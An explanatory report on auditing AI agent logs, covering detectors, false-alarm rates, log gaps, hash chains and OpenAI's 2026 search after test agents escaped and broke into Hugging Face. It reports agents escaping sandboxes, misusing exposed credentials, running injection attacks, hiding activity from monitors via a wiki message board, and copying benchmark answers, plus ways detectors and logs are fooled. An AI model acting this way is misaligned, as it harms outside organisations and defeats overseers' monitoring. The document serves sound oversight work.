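Another kind of check compares the permissions an agent has with the ones it uses. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends continual software checks for unused permissions and periodic reviews by people. Suppose the office agent's account can also delete records and export the whole database, and the log shows that it has done neither in three months. The shop can probably remove both permissions. A person should decide, because the log doesn't show future needs, such as issuing vouchers in January. AWS also recommends more frequent reviews for agents with broad permissions or write access to production data, and immediate alerts when anyone changes an agent's permissions.

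This comparison would not reveal the six lookups, because the agent made them with its permission to read customer records, which it uses every day for legitimate work.

The shop could instead look for departures from the agent's usual behaviour. Forty-six lookups for forty emails would stand out if the agent normally makes one per email. But if the agent has opened extra records since its first day, extra lookups are part of its usual behaviour and won't stand out.

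Comparing groups of traces partly solves this problem. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that summarises each action, places similar actions close together on a map and highlights areas where one group of agents is over-represented. People then decide whether the difference is a problem. On the coding benchmark Commit0, the tool highlighted a cluster of actions in which one model, MiniMax-M2.5, searched the project's history and copied the code it was supposed to write. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50% to 18.8%. In three tests, people following the tool's suggested order reached a confirmed violation after one to four actions on average, compared with six to 91 in random order. The shop could compare a new model's traces with the old model's in the same way, but this would not reveal behaviour that both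 models shared.

Developers also train detectors on examples of hijacked and normal sessions. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) found that detectors trained on one benchmark did no better than chance on another. One detector relied heavily on the length of the text that the agent's tools returned. Adding 1,200 characters to the attacker's text, as anyone emailing the shop could do, cut its sensitivity from 77% to 3%.

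A language model can read for meaning, so it is better suited to a permission limit that depends on purpose. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt that has a model read the user's request and the agent's actions and judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. They ran it on two benchmarks without training on either. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of harmless ones on the first benchmark, and 87% and 31% on the second. Because the false alarm rate varies this much, an operator has to measure it on its own sessions. AlignmentCheck also doesn't read what the tools return, so at the shop it couldn't detect that a customer's order number led to her brother's record.

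The model may also need a description of what to look for. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent that was searching a project's history for the answer to its task, Claude described this as a routine step. Claude identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) advises starting with a general question, then reading transcripts to narrow it to specific conditions. At the shop, "Did the agent do anything wrong?" would probably produce poor results. A better question would be whether the agent opened the record of anyone who hadn't requested a refund, and whether a refund required opening it.

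A human reviewer can ask the clerk what she meant by "answer refund requests", but human reviewers are slow and sometimes disagree. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches stored agent sessions for a chosen kind of bad behaviour. Pairs of people checked 100 cases that a language model had already confirmed. Both people agreed with the model in 84 cases, both disagreed with it in five, and they disagreed with each other in the remaining 11.

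### Unhappy users as a signal

An auditor can use users' reactions to choose sessions, because users sometimes react when an agent does something wrong. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used language models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT supplied one that deleted entire rows. The mistake was apparent only from the user's dismay after running the macro.

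Auditing only conversations in which the mood worsens can find more violations for the same amount of reading, but it misses most of them. Suppose the mood worsens in one conversation in ten, and that 2% of those conversations contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. An auditor who reads 1,000 of the worsening conversations will find about 20 violations, instead of about 11 in a random 1,000. But about 82% of all violations are in conversations where the mood doesn't worsen, which she won't read.

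The signal also depends on someone noticing a bad result. The clerk got all forty replies she wanted, so an auditor would see no sign of the six lookups in her mood.

### Ninety violations among 10,000 false alarms

Suppose an operator runs a million sessions, 100 of which contain a violation. Its audit has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The audit catches 90 violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, or about 10,000, so only about one alarm in 112 is real. At ten minutes each, people would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the flagged sessions.

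In general, if a share *r* of sessions contain a violation, the share of alarms that are real is

*r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

When *r* is tiny, harmless sessions so outnumber the others that even a small *f* can produce more false alarms than real ones. In this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 11,000 for half the alarms to be real.

Security researchers have known about this problem for decades. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) traces it to Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper on intrusion detection, and finds that most newer machine-learning detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100. Some developers still underestimate it. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a search for malicious commands that produced far more false alarms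 than its developers expected.

Tests on agents often include so many attacks that they hide the problem of false alarms. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. One detector scored a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. Abbasi and colleagues calculated that it would raise about 12 false alarms for every real one if 2% of sessions were hijacked.

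Zhang and colleagues' system would have the same difficulty. At the rates from its main test, it would catch about 73 of the 100 violations in a million sessions and raise about 59,000 false alarms. The score used to refine it also suits this workload poorly, because it weights sensitivity and false alarms equally. Raising sensitivity by one percentage point would catch one more violation here, while raising the false alarm rate by one point would add 10,000 sessions to read.

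An operator can set its audit to raise far fewer alarms. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that a monitor at OpenAI covered tens of millions of coding-agent sessions by staff in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, or fewer than one per 10,000 sessions. Many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. A stricter threshold usually lowers sensitivity, though, and OpenAI has limited evidence about its monitor's sensitivity. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported and some they hadn't, but this doesn't show how many incidents both the monitor and employees missed.

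### Sorting the alarms and measuring the misses

A second review by a stronger language model can reduce the number of flagged sessions that people have to read. Suppose the model reads 10,089 flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the real violations and 2% of the false alarms. People then have about 281 sessions to read, of which 81 contain a violation, and they need 47 hours instead of 1,700. However, the model also discards nine real violations that the first review had flagged.

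The 2% may be optimistic, because the sessions that the first check gets wrong tend to be confusing, so a second reader will see a disproportionate number of hard ones. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless ones chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

There is good evidence that a cheap check before a language model reads the sessions saves money. Min and colleagues gave three search methods the same budget of 10 million tokens. A language model that read sessions directly found an average of 17 with the behaviour in question. Searching for keywords first raised the average to 37, and using purpose-built rules that also covered errors and the order of events raised it to 57.

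None of this measures how many violations the audit misses. To estimate that, the shop could create 50 sessions in which an agent opens a needless record in a test account, mix them into the log and count how many the auditors report. If they report 40, the sensitivity for that kind of violation is about 80%, and probably between 67% and 89%. Planted cases also show whether the people who do the final review are still paying attention. Sheahan's team similarly tested its language models on a set of conversations that contained more problems than normal traffic does. Such a set is good for measuring sensitivity, but a much smaller share of alarms will be real in ordinary use.

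The planted cases have to vary. In one benchmark that Abbasi and colleagues used, 99.6% of the hijacked sessions contained at least one of five fixed phrases, and none of the harmless sessions did. A detector could score almost perfectly by learning those phrases, but it would then miss an attacker who used different words.

Planting also covers only the violations the operator has thought of. To find others, the operator should keep reading a random sample alongside the targeted one and check whether the selector would have picked the sessions where violations turn up. Min and colleagues compared their selector with a language model that read sessions directly, for three kinds of behaviour. For agents that overwrote a whole file after an editing conflict, the selector found all eight of the cases the model had found. For agents that claimed success despite unresolved problems, it found only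 42 of 67. Its rule looked for a reassuring message after a tool error, so it missed cases in which the user had reported the problem and no tool had failed. An operator who finds such a gap can write another rule to cover it.

Auditors who read a random sample of a few hundred sessions will find a blind spot like that one, because the behaviour was common, but they will almost certainly miss the ten violations that the first check missed in the million-session example. For a 95% chance of finding even one, they would have to read about a quarter of the 990,000 sessions that the check passed.

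## Missing log entries and what an agent's log must contain

An audit can only find violations that reached the log, however well the operator chooses which sessions to read. OpenAI offers organisations that build on its models an audit log of administrative changes to their accounts, such as new API keys and new users. In November 2025, OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones. It failed to set a variable that one of them needed to publish log events, so requests to that service no longer left entries in the log.

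OpenAI (2026) explains that an unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring that might have caught the gap, and that it had no alert for a fall in the number of events. It learned of the gap from a customer. It opened an incident on 19 February 2026 and deployed a fix a little over two hours later. By then the log had been incomplete for at least eleven weeks.

The gap affected 18 types of event. OpenAI began restoring entries from other databases, but for six types it could reconstruct only the latest change to each item. If someone raised a project's rate limit in December and lowered it again in January, the restored log would show only the January change. The restored entries also don't identify the user or key that made each change, or the network address it came from, because OpenAI hadn't stored those details anywhere else.

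If an agent had used an administrator's login that December to create an API key for itself, a search of the log for new keys would have found nothing, just as if nobody had created one. An alert triggered by suspicious entries would not have fired. Numbering the entries as they arrived wouldn't have exposed the gap either, because a dropped event never receives a number.

OpenAI now watches for unexpected drops in the volume of each type of event. This works better for a company with many customers than for a single customer, which has too few events. A customer that creates an average of two keys a month will, by chance, create none in about one month in seven. The customer could instead create and delete a dummy key every morning and check that both entries appear in the log.

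Missing entries also weaken what an auditor can conclude from a clean sample. If she finds no violations in 300 sampled sessions, the 1% upper bound on the share of sessions with violations applies only to sessions in the log. She seldom knows how many sessions are missing. If 3% of all sessions never reached the log, every one of those could contain a violation, so the bound for all sessions rises to about 4%.

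### Five conditions for a verdict

A log with an entry for every action can still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions for a defensible verdict on what an agent did. If any condition fails, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

| Condition | The auditor's question | What the shop's log needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | Which customer record the agent opened, not just that it queried the database |
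| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | Failed attempts, retries and approvals as well as successful lookups |
| Decidable rules | Did the action comply? | Every fact the permission limit depends on |
| Attribution | Who was responsible? | The clerk who set the task, the agent and any sub-agent |
| Integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

OpenAI's restored entries can show that somebody created a key, but not who, so an auditor couldn't use them to check a rule that only administrators may create keys.

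A list of completed actions is easily mistaken for a record of the whole run. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the message and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log holds only the sent email, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent it normally or was working around a block. The log would need explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. Without them, a missing approval phase might mean that nobody approved anything or that nobody recorded the approval.

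### How one missing field makes a violation undecidable

Suppose the shop adds a rule that the office agent needs the clerk's approval before opening the record of a customer who hasn't written in. Monday's log lists all forty-six lookups with record numbers and times. The mailbox shows that forty of them were for customers who had written in, so those lookups complied. The other six required approval, but the log has no field for it, so the auditor can't tell whether the clerk approved them, refused them or never received a request.

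Nian and colleagues treat "undecidable" as a possible outcome alongside "comply" and "violate". A rule is decidable only if the relevant log entries still contain every field it depends on. Here the rule depends on the approval, which is missing from the entries. One saved message from the clerk, with a time and a record number, would let the auditor decide a case, but logging more lookups in the same format wouldn't help. The auditor can also ask the clerk, who may remember on Tuesday but probably won't a month later.

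This analysis covers only rules that software can check mechanically. Checking the shop's broader limit, that the agent should open a record only when a refund requires it, takes judgement even when no log field is missing.

Surapani and colleagues list the facts that bear on whether a tool call was authorised. With the approval added, an entry for the lookup of the brother's record might contain the following:

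| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who passed the task to whom | Clerk to office agent |
| Operation | Read |
| Target | Customer record 2207 |
| Arguments | Search by order number 8841 |
| Permission limit in force | Refund requests, version 3 |
| Session and time | Monday's session, 10:14 |
| What prompted the call | A customer's email quoting order 8841 |
| Approval | Clerk, 10:13, for record 2207 only |

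Standards for such entries are still in draft, and some require less information. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested but not arguments such as an email's recipient. An auditor with only those fields could tell that the agent sent an email, but not whether it went to a customer or a stranger.

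### Evidence that better logs are needed and practical

Nian and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence, all from tools they developed. One is a scan of the code of six prominent open-source agent projects, in which they report 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the language model without validating it. They argue that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

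That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since the scan looked for security flaws and didn't measure what the projects log. Some of the findings may also be false positives. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, an automatic triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives. Most of those reflected OpenClaw's unusual approach to trusting plug-ins, so the share may be different for the six projects.

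Aegis, a gate that also writes a signed record of each tool call, suggests that better logging is practical. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so speed is a weak reason for keeping poor logs, at least in the frameworks that Aegis supports. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its records covered the tool's arguments and output, but only part of the chain of delegation behind each call.

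The remaining experiments tested whether an auditor can work without a log. A secret key sets a faint statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, and anyone with the key can use the pattern to estimate which agent wrote which part of a joint text. In groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When Nian and colleagues stripped out all the agents' identifiers, its success rate at identifying the agents was only 22–24%, compared with at most about 4% for rival methods. The technique must be set up before the agents run, and it identifies only who wrote a text, so it would miss actions such as six needless lookups that left no trace in any email.

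Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. They also don't specify how complete a log has to be, because that depends on the risks and rules of each deployment.

### Checking the log against another record

An agent's own log can't prove an operator's claim that the agent logs every external action. If the office agent makes forty-six lookups one Monday and logs them all, and on another Monday makes forty-seven and leaves one out, the two logs could be identical, in which case no method of reading them could tell the days apart. Zhao proves this in general and concludes that supporting such a claim requires evidence that would reveal an unrecorded action, such as a record that neither the agent nor the team running it writes.

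The shop's database can keep such a record by listing every lookup itself. Software then searches the agent's log for an entry matching each lookup in the database's list. A lookup without a matching entry is an omission. The software also checks each entry in the agent's log against the database's list to find entries for lookups that never happened. Matching is much easier if both records include a shared identifier for each action.

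The auditor should draw her sample from the database's list of lookups, because a sample drawn from the agent's log can never include a lookup that the log omits. Reconciling the list with the log takes little computation, so software can do it for every lookup, leaving people to judge a sample of the matched ones.

Zhao illustrates the method with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy says that a person must approve each external email with an attachment in advance. An authorisation server records the approval, the recipient and a fingerprint of the attachment, and a mail gateway separately records what goes out. The agent's configuration, which shows only what the agent could do, can't establish whether it followed the policy in March. The auditor has to compare the three logs email by email:

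| What the logs contain | Verdict on the email |
|---|---|
| All three agree on the recipient and the attachment | Complied |
| The agent's log has a click on "confirm" in the chat, but the server's complete log has no approval | Violated |
| The agent's log mentions no approval, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
| The agent's log lists three emails and the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

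Supporting the firm's claim takes evidence about every email, while a single violation disproves it. Zhao advises the auditor to report the lost log as a record-keeping failure and not to assume a violation. This is fair to the agent, but an operator who faces consequences only for proven violations would benefit from keeping poor records. The shop's audit policy should therefore attach a consequence to missing logs as well.

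The auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. This is another reason for the clerk not to lend the agent her login. Reconciliation also covers only the routes included in the second record, so if the agent reads an old export of the customer database, neither list will show that it did.

### What a hash chain proves

Vendors often describe logs as tamper-proof. Usually they mean that the entries form a hash chain, which works as follows:

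1. The software writes the first entry and computes its hash, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the entry.
2. It puts that hash into the second entry and computes a new hash of the whole.
3. It does the same for every later entry, so that each one depends on all those before it.
4. To check the log, an auditor recomputes the hashes from the start and compares them with the stored ones.

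If someone edits the second entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the third. But someone who can rewrite the whole log can also recompute every later hash, and the altered chain will pass the check. An outside party can detect this by holding a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash taken at a known time. If anyone rewrites entries from before the checkpoint, the recomputed hash won't match it. Entries added after the last checkpoint can still be rewritten without detection until the next one is taken.

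Even a chain with checkpoints doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every action. Nian and colleagues point out that an operator can't repair an old log by signing it today, because the signature only helps detect changes made after signing.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the coding agent aider to show that a falsified log can still pass a hash-chain check. They changed aider's harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls and writes the log, so that it kept a hash chain but recorded falsehoods. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

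Harnesses also lose entries without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three in one reply, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it logs neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues found such gaps, or similar ones after calls with invalid arguments, in 19 of 28 runs with one model. They also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

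Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs and gave the altered and original versions to language models and to people. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

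A separate program did much better. It recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, every process the harness started, and every file it changed. Software then checked the harness's log against this record, and the record against the log. Dai and colleagues fixed the comparison rules before testing them on 84 runs. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no unaltered logs. It can still miss a false entry for the last tool output of a run, because the harness never sends that output back to the model.

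The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the method is still unproven on sessions that last for days. It also depends on an honest operator, because a dishonest one could rewrite both records. For the same 84 runs, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 exchanges with the model, and every one matched. An auditor who doesn't trust the operator could therefore ask the provider for its copies, if it keeps them.

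### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring of the system after its release, and let the organisation using the system monitor how it operates, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system.

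These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set two new dates:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts.

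Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under these rules, but the shop's refund agent probably wouldn't. Operators who break the rules risk fines, but the rules don't specify much of what an auditor needs. The appliedAI Institute notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. An exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12*, the log for that use must include the period of use, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified it.

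For other agents, Article 12 doesn't list the approval or the tool's arguments as required fields. Zhao adds that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim, or who should write them. An operator could therefore log a lot and still be unable to show whether its agent stayed within the permission limit. International and European standards on AI logging were close to completion in September 2026 and may fill some of these gaps.

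A six-month retention period can also be too short. In August 2026, Anthropic's review of its cyber-security tests found an incident from January. A company that deleted its transcripts after six months would probably have had no record of such an incident by then.

### Privacy, theft and how long to keep a log

A log that keeps everything the agent read would contain a copy of all forty-six customer records, including the six the agent shouldn't have opened. Every auditor who reads the session would then see those six customers' details too. A thief who obtained the log would have the records without breaking into the database, and might also find passwords or keys that the agent had used.

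Attribution also requires personal data about staff. The details OpenAI lost included users' identities, network addresses and technical fingerprints of their connections. These would have helped an investigator identify who created a key, but they also reveal something about where and how people work.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs. They suggest selective recording, redaction and encryption, but don't establish which would leave enough detail for an audit. Zhao omits privacy from his main analysis and advises only that the second record hold no more fields than the audit rule needs and that access and storage time be limited.

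That advice works well for the six lookups. To check them, the auditor needs the record numbers, the times, the approvals and a reference to the relevant emails, but not the contents of the customer records. For an outgoing attachment, the log can store a hash so that she can confirm which file the agent sent without keeping another copy. But a hash gives little protection to short data such as phone numbers, because anyone can compute the hashes of all ten-digit numbers and look for a match.

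Some violations are visible only in the contents. To catch an agent that put one customer's address in a reply to another, the auditor has to read the reply. The shop could keep full contents for a limited time, or longer for sessions under investigation, and keep the bare fields for much longer. If the log uses a hash chain, the shop can store the contents separately and put only their hashes in the chain, so that deleting the contents later leaves the chain intact.

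How long to keep the contents depends on how long the shop expects a problem to go undetected. Thirty days may be enough if it audits every week and customers complain quickly. But OpenAI's gap lasted at least eleven weeks, and a shop with a thirty-day limit would by then have only the bare fields for most of the period it needed to reconstruct. Keeping contents for a year would avoid this, but there would be more data to steal and more to search through. For a refund agent, three or four months of contents and a year or more of bare fields seems a reasonable compromise, provided the shop also records who opens the log.

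## OpenAI's search through 50 petabytes of agent records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later its staff linked it to the attack. OpenAI then had to find out what else its agents had done on other people's systems.

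OpenAI's investigation began with the Hugging Face attack. In August, its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* disclosed that the agents had also used exposed credentials belonging to other third parties. About 100 people took part in the investigation in some way and found evidence of other incidents while doing so, according to *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Reuters had earlier reported that company lawyers discouraged investigators from pursuing those incidents. OpenAI denies this. It later searched its agents' past records more widely.

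OpenAI was using these agents in training, testing and research, not in ChatGPT or another product. (ChatGPT users were affected because OpenAI had been using their images as training data, and agents posted 53 of the images online.) In the cyber-security tests, OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its products have. The search therefore gives only indirect evidence of how often a deployed agent, such as the refund shop's, would break its permission limit. It gives better evidence of what an operator has to do, and spend, to find violations months later.

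### Half a million dollars a day

OpenAI has about 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records to search. It estimates that one person would need 66 million years to read that much plain text, which implies reading roughly 240 words a minute without a break.

Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* reports that OpenAI works back through the records month by month. It first searches broadly for possible cases, then AI models narrow the results in three passes, and human investigators look at each remaining case. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* adds that the search covers unauthorised access or changes to websites, actions involving passwords, and the use of APIs and sensitive credentials.

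The review uses about 7,000 graphics processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. The Guardian reported the same daily cost on 3 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). That cost works out to about $3 per processor per hour, so it probably covers the computing but not the investigators' salaries. In September, OpenAI expected the review to take months. Six months at $500,000 a day would cost about $90 million.

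By the end of September, the search had found no other compromise as serious as the one at Hugging Face. OpenAI still expected to find more cases, some of them months old.

### What a notice means

OpenAI notifies an organisation if a model bypassed its security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its systems. In doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether the data was meant to be public, the company prefers to send a notice. It had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* lists the kinds of activity involved:

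- getting past access controls
- using login details or keys that someone had left exposed in public
- entering instructions into a website or service so that it runs them (query or command injection)
- reaching the internal workings of running software that the agent wasn't meant to access
- "agent spam", in which agents post on other people's sites and leave them with something to clean up

OpenAI cautions that a notice "does not mean that any private information was accessed" or that anyone's system was compromised. But an organisation that has received no notice can't conclude the agents left it alone, because OpenAI started with the most serious cases and hadn't finished.

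A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke its permission limit, either, because the criteria concern the effect on the third party. OpenAI admits in a statement quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* that some models "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". An agent with too few restrictions could overload a website without breaking any rule its operator had set. An auditor who checked only for violations would pass that session, so an operator reviewing past activity also has to look for harm to outsiders.

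OpenAI generally withholds the organisations' names and lets them decide whether to go public. According to the AI newsletter thezvi, Mackenzie Arnold objects that other incident-reporting systems don't work this way and allow a delay of 90 days at most. The newsletter adds that a company could bribe or threaten a victim to stay silent. OpenAI's policy spares organisations unwanted publicity, but nobody outside the company can check the total.

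OpenAI has notified victims late for different reasons. In June, agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and informed the state after a 48-hour review, so nearly all of the delay came before the discovery. OpenAI had known since mid-August that agents had got into an Australian Medicare portal, but it didn't send the first notice until 10 September. Faster searching would have shortened the New South Wales delay, but the Medicare case also needed a deadline for notifying the victim.

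### From two dozen incidents to tens of thousands

Published figures for the number of incidents differ by a factor of a thousand or so, because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| About two dozen | Incidents OpenAI had found, as estimated by one person briefed on the matter | Mid-September |
| More than 15 | OpenAI incidents that the company or anyone else had made public | 25 September |
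| More than 100 | Organisations OpenAI had notified | 26 September |
| Tens of thousands | Potential incidents under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic together | 26 September |
| At least 80 | Incidents cited in a lawsuit by California's attorney general | 16 November |

The largest figure comes from the news site Axios. The newsletter thezvi repeats it, first calling these "security incidents" and later "potential incidents". The second description is safer because these are leads that someone still has to check. Some will be false alarms, and many may belong to the same incident, since one group of agents can leave thousands of suspicious entries. The figure also combines two companies, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's count of notified organisations to estimate how many leads are real.

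California's figure is an allegation in a lawsuit. According to Inc. Russia, the state says most of these episodes had never been made public. OpenAI denies that it neglected safety and argues that the suit singles it out for a problem all large developers share.

### What outsiders found

People outside OpenAI uncovered many of the incidents. One of the largest took place on DseWiki, a mostly dormant German-language wiki about programming. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found that agents had used the wiki as a message board for about two months. The agents made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a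 backup page for the others to find.

The wiki's pages gave the researchers a record that OpenAI didn't control, but the record couldn't prove who ran the agents. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, but anyone can choose such a name. The edits stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI came to the site. The collective inferred that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. This is plausible, but the timing alone can't show who knew or when.

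OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and didn't say in its statement when it had found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. On 16 September, it published a framework for disclosing such incidents in future.

Transluce, an AI research non-profit, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil-rights website of the US Department of Education. It also found that OpenAI agents had bypassed anti-bot controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI responded that much of this overlapped with cases it was already investigating. OpenAI may therefore have found some of these cases before Transluce did, even if Transluce published them first.

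Even the basic facts of a case can stay in dispute. The New York Times, as quoted by thezvi, reported that an agent had used login details it found online to pull data from the US Census Bureau's website. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had accessed information there but said it had found no evidence of unauthorised access. To settle this, an investigator would need the agent's log to see which credentials it used and the Bureau's log to see what those credentials gave access to.

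Public traces also leave out the agent's instructions. They can show that an agent tried to get past a website's defences, but not whether someone had told it to, what its permission limit was, or which company's staff were supposed to be monitoring it.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave access to its internal records to two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to Nolan, they had a few days on site, and their investigation covered roughly the week around the breach. That was enough to study one attack in detail, but the wiki incident fell outside that week.

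ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire in November. The four firms will get access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. But their announced tasks mostly concern how current models behave and whether safeguards work, so OpenAI still runs the search for past victims.

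### What a smaller search would have found

Suppose OpenAI had read a random 3% of all sessions to save money, and the records contained one relevant session for each of 100 affected organisations. The sample would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of those 100 sessions. If the computing cost fell in proportion, reading the sample would have cost $15,000 a day instead of $500,000. OpenAI would probably have learned that it had a problem, but it would have identified only about three of the organisations, and the other 97 would have received no notice.

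Some organisations were surely affected in many sessions, as DseWiki was, and a sample would find those more easily. It would be most likely to miss an organisation that one agent broke into once, which may also be the least likely to have noticed anything itself.

Anthropic's experience was similar. The Hugging Face attack prompted it to check its own past test runs, and it disclosed the first results on 30 July. That first review covered about 0.03% of the transcripts Anthropic eventually scanned but found three of the four incidents, probably because staff had chosen tests where trouble was likely. It was an efficient way to show that there was a problem, but it missed the fourth incident, so one affected party had to wait for the larger search.

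Anthropic's four incidents and OpenAI's 100 notices aren't directly comparable. Anthropic counted incidents in which its models reached real systems during cyber-security tests, while OpenAI counted organisations, including those whose websites its agents filled with spam.

### What OpenAI knew before July

Sampling helps discover a problem only if nobody has found it already. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a timeline showing how much the company could see. Most of the events took place on Artifactory, a server that supplied software packages to the test machines.

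| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first message for other agents on the package server | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | A team saw messages and forbidden internet access in late May |
| 26 June | Gained administrator access to the server | |
| 4 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff opened a security incident the next day |
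| 8 July | Rebuilt the message board and regained internet access | |
| 11 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led staff to the agents |

OpenAI therefore had an example of the problem more than six weeks before the attack, without drawing a sample. But the message board and what it meant "were not apparent to the leaders" who handled the outage in July. They removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon made a new one.

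There were other signs. In May, OpenAI described how an internal model had got around its restrictions to post test results on GitHub, though it had been told to post them to an internal Slack channel (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI now concedes in its report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*).

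### Whether an earlier sample would have helped

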